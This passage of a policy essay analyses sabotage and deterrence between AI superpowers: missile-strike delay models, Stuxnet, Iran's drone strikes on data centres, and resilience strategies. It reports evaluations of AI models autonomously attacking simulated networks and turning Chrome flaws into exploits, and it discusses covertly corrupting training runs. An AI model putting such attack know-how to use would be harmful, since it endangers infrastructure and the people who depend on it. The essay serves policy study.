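Missiles would do more lasting damage than malware, so they help show the most time sabotage could gain. One quantitative model of missile strikes starts from the computation a country might need to train a superintelligence. It projects how much computing power the United States and China will have, and how quickly better algorithms will reduce the amount they need. It then removes some of a country's computing power and calculates the resulting delay. The scenarios differ in how many chips the attackers destroy, whether they also hit chip factories, and whether they keep striking as the victim rebuilds.

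In this model, strikes on data centres alone cause little delay, even if they destroy 90% of a country's computing, because the industry adds more capacity each year than it did the year before. Attacks on chip factories cause a peak delay nearly ten times as long, but they work best early, when governments have the least evidence that an attack is necessary. Later, the victim already has most of the chips it needs. The longest delays come from attacking both data centres and factories, then destroying 90% of new computing every month.

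In the model, sabotage would delay a project by roughly one to five years, and by at most three if the strike comes in the last year before superintelligence. The victim can recover some of the lost time by concentrating the chips it has left. Its government could nearly cancel the effect of a single combined strike on data centres and factories by giving nine-tenths of the remaining chips to the leading company. After a weaker attack, that company could end up with more computing power than it would have had in peacetime.

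The results depend on uncertain forecasts of chip production and of how far AI will speed up AI research. The model covers only attacks on computing, not the loss of power stations or key researchers. It also assumes that the victim keeps building at the planned pace, whatever the cost. Investors and insurers might well refuse to pay for data centres that are being bombed, which would lengthen the delay unless the government stepped in. But the model also assumes that the attacks succeed, which would require destroying several dozen well-separated targets in a nuclear-armed country.

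Langner's two-year limit for an all-out attack on Natanz is of the same order, and in both cases the victim's ability to replace what it lost limits the delay. A covert attack that leaves most of the chips working should gain much less time than bombing, unless the attackers can keep repeating it.

### AI as attacker and defender

AI may change these estimates by making cyberattacks cheaper. In July 2026, CAISI and its British counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), tested Kimi K3, a new model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated company network of about 20 machines, on which a full attack involves 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most capable American models completed it in six and seven.

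A second test used 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. The leading American models turned about half of them into attacks that let an intruder run any code, the most serious outcome, while Kimi K3 failed to do this with any of them. Some of the work that probably took Stuxnet's developers months would now be much quicker.

The simulated network was an easy target, though. It had no defenders, the models faced no penalty for setting off alarms, and the designers had deliberately left a way through. UK AISI and CAISI conclude only that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once given initial access. A well-run AI company should be harder to break into, and a successful intruder would still have to damage a training run without anyone noticing, which neither test measured.

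Defenders can use the same models to find and fix flaws in their own software before anyone attacks. They have the source code and can start early, so they may eventually have the advantage with ordinary software flaws. Better software does much less to stop a dishonest employee. For now, the strongest models on these tests are American, so the United States has better tools than China for attacking the other's projects and protecting its own, even though China has more reason to want the leader slowed down.

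## Can covert sabotage deter a rival state?

Covert sabotage can slow a rival down, but it probably can't deter one by itself. A state that expects sabotage may still think its AI project is worth trying. If it did hold back, it would be largely for fear of the open attacks that could follow. Stuxnet's target, Iran, also had no nuclear weapons, so its response is a poor guide to how a nuclear-armed rival would respond.

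### Secret attacks and public threats

Stuxnet worked best while the Iranians blamed the failures on their own machines. But a threat can deter a government only if the government knows about it. Hendrycks and colleagues accept this when they call for each side's readiness to attack to be common knowledge, yet their example of covert sabotage is an operation its makers wanted to keep secret.

Secrecy and deterrence are more compatible than they seem, because a state can advertise a capability without revealing any particular operation, as governments have long done with spying. And if MAIM works by preemption, as Hendrycks and Khoja argue, the victim does not need to know who was responsible.

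The threat of sabotage deters a rival only if the rival believes the sabotage would work. A nuclear power can test a missile in public without making it much easier for rivals to stop. But a government that demonstrated how to corrupt a training run would show its rival which vulnerability to fix. If the government only claims that it can do this, the rival may suspect a bluff.

A reputation for covert sabotage can help deter rivals. Once Stuxnet was public, other governments had good reason to believe that the United States and Israel could reach computers with no internet connection. The political scientist James Fearon explains how such a belief might restrain a state in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from the research organisation RAND and the University of Pennsylvania. An army that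 suspects hackers are inside its systems can't tell sabotage from ordinary faults, so it becomes less confident about starting any complex operation. Fearon calls this potentially "a mild force for peace" if both sides have the problem. AI developers could come to doubt their training runs in the same way. However, Iran kept installing centrifuges after 2010, even though it had good reason to doubt its own systems.

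Secrecy also makes it hard to send a warning. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, if all other communication fails, a state can use early attacks to show a rival that it has crossed a line. Sabotage that passes for a hardware fault can't send that message, because developers who blame bad luck will try again. To serve as a warning, an attack has to be recognisable as an attack even if nobody claims it, as the later explosions at Natanz were. In a race between two countries, the victim would have little trouble guessing who did it, so the attacker would lose most of the protection of secrecy.

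### Denial and punishment

Strategists distinguish deterrence by denial from deterrence by punishment. Denial makes an act likely to fail, for instance by arming an ally that a neighbour might invade. Punishment threatens further harm in response, such as sanctions on the invader. Sabotaging an AI project is denial, while threatening a rival's other assets, as at the top of the escalation ladder, is punishment. David Abecassis of MIRI notes that denial is often considered more stable, but that it may not deter a rival unless failure is almost certain.

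Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND doubt that the threat of sabotage would be enough to deter a state. In a passage that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, they argue that halting a project would entail "essentially the same costs as being the victim of a MAIM attack". The state loses its programme whether it halts or is sabotaged, so going ahead at least gives it a chance of keeping the programme.

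To deter a state, sabotage may have to cut its chance of success drastically. Suppose, for illustration, that success is worth 100 to the state, the project costs 10, and giving up is worth 0. If the chance of success is *p*, the expected gain from going ahead is 100*p* − 10, so a risk-neutral state (one that cares only about the average outcome) would give up only if sabotage cut *p* below 10%. Even if sabotage halved the chance from 60% to 30%, the project would still have an expected gain of 20.

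| Invented case | The state gives up if its chance of success is below |
|---|---|
| Success is worth 100 and the project costs 10 | 10% |
| The same, but leaders weigh losses three times as heavily as gains | 25% |
| The same as the first case, plus a penalty of 40 for trying | 50% |
| The same as the first case, but the state has already spent nine-tenths of the money | 1% |

Abecassis concedes that risk aversion, the most natural reply to the RAND objection, has some force. Leaders who hate losing a huge investment, or who fear starting a conflict, might hold back even if the average outcome favours going ahead. In the example, weighing losses three times as heavily raises the threshold to 25%, which is still high for covert attacks that usually cause delays. Abecassis also thinks that because superintelligence is so new, fear or ambition might lead leaders to take more risks than usual.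 Governments might let private companies press on because any interference could lose the country its lead.

The penalty deters more than the caution does, which is why Abecassis expects MAIM to drift from denial towards punishment, where uncontrolled escalation is much more likely. Money already spent can't be recovered, so it gives a state no reason to stop, and the threat loses force as the project advances. This is also a problem for MAIM because intelligence recursion, the main activity it is meant to deter, comes late in the process.

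All four thresholds fall if giving up means a rival reaches superintelligence instead. Under MAIM, the rival would face sabotage too, but a government would need a lot of confidence in its own saboteurs before it stopped work for that reason.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even if it fails to stop a determined rival. Threats can slow the rival by making it spend on protection. They may also lead it to choose safer methods if the other states reserve their worst threats for the riskiest ones, such as recursion. And if the rival hardens its project and refuses all talks and inspections, the other states learn something about its intentions and can prepare.

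This is a better defence of sabotage than of deterrence. Stuxnet also offers some support for using sabotage to slow a rival, rather than to deter one. Hendrycks and Khoja go further, saying they don't believe that in practice a state would seek dominance at all costs if it anticipated the response they describe. But that response includes escalating interventions and threats of more severe sabotage, so on their account much of covert sabotage's power to deter comes from the prospect of overt attacks.

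### An opponent that can hit back

Iran had no nuclear weapons when Stuxnet struck and little ability to attack the United States with conventional ones, but it still retaliated. Between late 2011 and 2013, hackers working for Iran flooded the websites of dozens of American banks with traffic, locking out customers. In August 2012, malware that American officials blamed on Iran wiped data from some 30,000 computers at Saudi Aramco, the Saudi state oil company. A 2013 briefing by the US National Security Agency, later published by the Intercept, described the bank attacks as retaliation for Western activities against Iran's nuclear sector. Those activities included more than Stuxnet, but the worm was surely part of the grievance.

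Neither side went to war, and the banks and Aramco recovered. Iran's response therefore supports the view that a state can sabotage a weaker rival and withstand the retaliation. It also shows that retaliation can hit companies that had nothing to do with the sabotage. If the United States sabotaged China, or China sabotaged the United States, the target could do far more damage in return than Iran did.

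North Korea may be a closer parallel, because it already had nuclear weapons. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists American cyber sabotage of North Korea's nuclear programme among its precedents, along with Stuxnet and the Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear work. North Korea didn't start a war over the sabotage, but it didn't give up its weapons either. It is also much weaker than China. Barnett and Scher point out that most historical sabotage took place during wars.

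Wildeford and co-author Oscar Delaney think fear of escalation could deter the saboteur instead. In a 2018 review of its nuclear policy, the US government declared that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney argue that China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war, in which case China's threat to sabotage American projects would not be credible.

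Hendrycks and Khoja cite much the same American position for the opposite purpose. They argue that a threat can work without a precise red line, because nobody knows exactly how bad a cyberattack would have to be before the United States used nuclear weapons, yet no rival has taken down its power grid. That is a fair point, but the example helps Wildeford and Delaney at least as much. The threat in it protects infrastructure from cyberattack, and the third rung of the ladder involves attacking a data centre's power supply.

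The nuclear worry applies much less to hidden tampering, which kills nobody and may go unnoticed. The editors of Kreps and colleagues observe that covert attacks undermine deterrence by punishment, since the victim can't be sure whom to punish. A great power is thus more likely to risk covert sabotage than any other form of attack, even though it is the least likely to stop a determined rival.

China might not want to attack. In the same collection, Mueller suggests that Beijing might let the Americans reach advanced AI first, steal what it could, and count on putting the technology to better use. Sabotage would then be counterproductive. Fearon doubts that advanced AI would allow a reliable disarming strike on a well-prepared nuclear power, or give its owner much leverage over one. If Chinese leaders agree, they have less reason to take risks to keep the United States from developing it.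 Mueller would reply that their beliefs matter more than the facts, and that a false alarm could provoke an attack as easily as a real one.

### Judging when to attack

A saboteur has to know when a rival's project has become dangerous enough to justify an attack. Inspectors reported on Natanz every quarter, but nobody does the same for AI projects. Wildeford and Delaney add that AI has no equivalent of a missile launch. A country can approach superintelligence by what strategists call salami slicing, taking small steps that are each too minor to justify an attack.

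Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that spies can track chips and data centres fairly well, but that better algorithms are much harder to see. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, senior officials from both the outgoing and the incoming American administrations said that it had surprised them. Arnold worries that Washington might see China stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud service and mistake it for a bid for dominance, or might miss a real bid that relied on a new design.

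The second mistake could be fatal, so each side has a reason to err towards attacking. Each also knows that the other has this reason, which gives it another reason to strike first. Espionage could reduce the uncertainty, but Arnold points out that a spy who can judge a rival's progress can often steal its methods too. The rival might respond by tightening secrecy or spreading false information about its progress.

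Hendrycks and colleagues hope that the threat of sabotage will give states the leverage to demand inspections. Abecassis finds this circular, because a state needs to know what its rival is doing before it can make a credible threat, and it would get that knowledge only from the inspections. This objection slightly overstates the problem, because intelligence agencies already know something about foreign AI projects, and a government could use an imprecise threat to get better information. But it would have to make that threat before it had the better information, when the risk of a mistake is greatest.

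Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs make conflict more likely, but they attribute these dangers to the race to superintelligence itself. They argue that states would spy on foreign laboratories and prepare cyberattacks on them even if nobody had proposed MAIM, and that talks, inspections and an agreed escalation ladder could make the result less chaotic. They also think that deterrence doesn't need exact red lines and that governments can clarify their limits as they go.

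Any proposal for a world with two AI superpowers has to deal with bad intelligence, so MAIM isn't solely to blame for that problem. But a declared policy of sabotage makes it worse by giving each side a stronger reason to hide its work and to read the other's secrecy as a threat. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr repeats the RAND critics' warning of "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) conclude in *Against racing to AGI* that both a race and a deterrence regime would raise the risk of nuclear escalation, but they can't tell which would raise it more.

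### If covert sabotage stops working

Covert sabotage could stop working as governments tighten security and developers use AI to fix their own software. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that if important projects became very resistant to hacking and other covert sabotage, deterrence would depend on threatening missile strikes. A state might then risk nuclear war by firing on a data centre because it wrongly believed its rival was training a dangerous model there.

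Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think that parts of this scenario would be enough to destabilize deterrence. A single nuclear-armed state that had lost its other options could be dangerous, even if the others could still hack their rivals. Hendrycks and Khoja make a similar point about Russia, which might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their models. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also note that few cyberattacks have had severe effects, even in wars involving states with strong cyber forces, so the covert option may already be weaker than MAIM assumes.

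The advice not to harden projects too heavily would be difficult to follow. According to Barnett and Scher, security would have to be strong enough to keep terrorists from stealing a model, but weak enough for a rival government to get in and wreck it. If security kept states out of an AI company's own systems, they might still be able to attack a data centre's power supply, so missiles wouldn't necessarily be the only option left. But such an attack would be overt and carry the risks that Wildeford and Delaney describe.

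In March 2026, during its war with the United States and Israel, Iran attacked Amazon's data centres in the Gulf with drones. Drones hit two in the United Arab Emirates, and a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain. The attacks cut power and damaged buildings, and water from the fire-suppression systems caused further damage. Banks and payment companies were among the customers that lost services, and Amazon advised clients to move their work to other regions.

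The strikes confirm that fairly cheap weapons can disable large commercial data centres, and that at least one government will treat them as targets. They provide little evidence of what China or the United States would do to the other. Iran was already at war, whereas a Chinese missile strike on a data centre in Virginia would start one, which is a much bigger decision than widening a war. Iran also had no nuclear weapons, and it hit buildings in third countries rather than on American soil. The sites ran ordinary cloud services, and Iran wasn't trying to stop anyone from building superintelligence. In Kreps and colleagues, Mueller had anticipated this sort of case, in which AI facilities come under fire in a war with other causes.

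Cloud customers could also move their work elsewhere, as they could after any large outage. An attacker would have to do much more to stop American AI development. Mazarr argues that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons, so the threat isn't credible. Hitting one leading project would take fewer strikes, but the attacker would need to know which project mattered most.

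### Resilience as an alternative

RAND researchers have since proposed that states make their AI projects hard to disable. Mazarr argues that MAIM gets the lesson of the Cold War backwards, because mutual assured destruction rested on each side's ability to strike back after an attack, while MAIM depends on each side remaining vulnerable to a first strike. Mazarr would instead spread out AI facilities, conceal some, and build in spare capacity, so that an attacker gains little. The United States and China would also promise not to attack each other's AI projects, while each continued its own research and watched the other's closely.

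Frelinger and Mueller (2026) take a similar approach in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and develop defences against whatever AI-enabled weapons its rivals build. The strategy aims to get the country through the transition without a disaster, whatever course AI development takes, and to leave its leaders with as many options as possible, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

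Iran's spare centrifuges gave it a crude form of resilience to sabotage, and AI developers already have a better form in the saved copies of their models. Resilience also protects against criminals and accidents, so much of the spending on it would be worthwhile even if no foreign government ever attacked.

Hendrycks and Khoja would object that heavily protected AI projects might panic a rival into attacking early. Whether they are right depends largely on how fast superintelligence arrives. Mazarr expects it to come in many small steps and at different times in different fields, which would give a lagging country time to adapt. If a recursion instead carried one country far ahead within months, resilience would protect the leader's project too, and rivals would be unable to stop it even if the leader were about to lose control of its AI.
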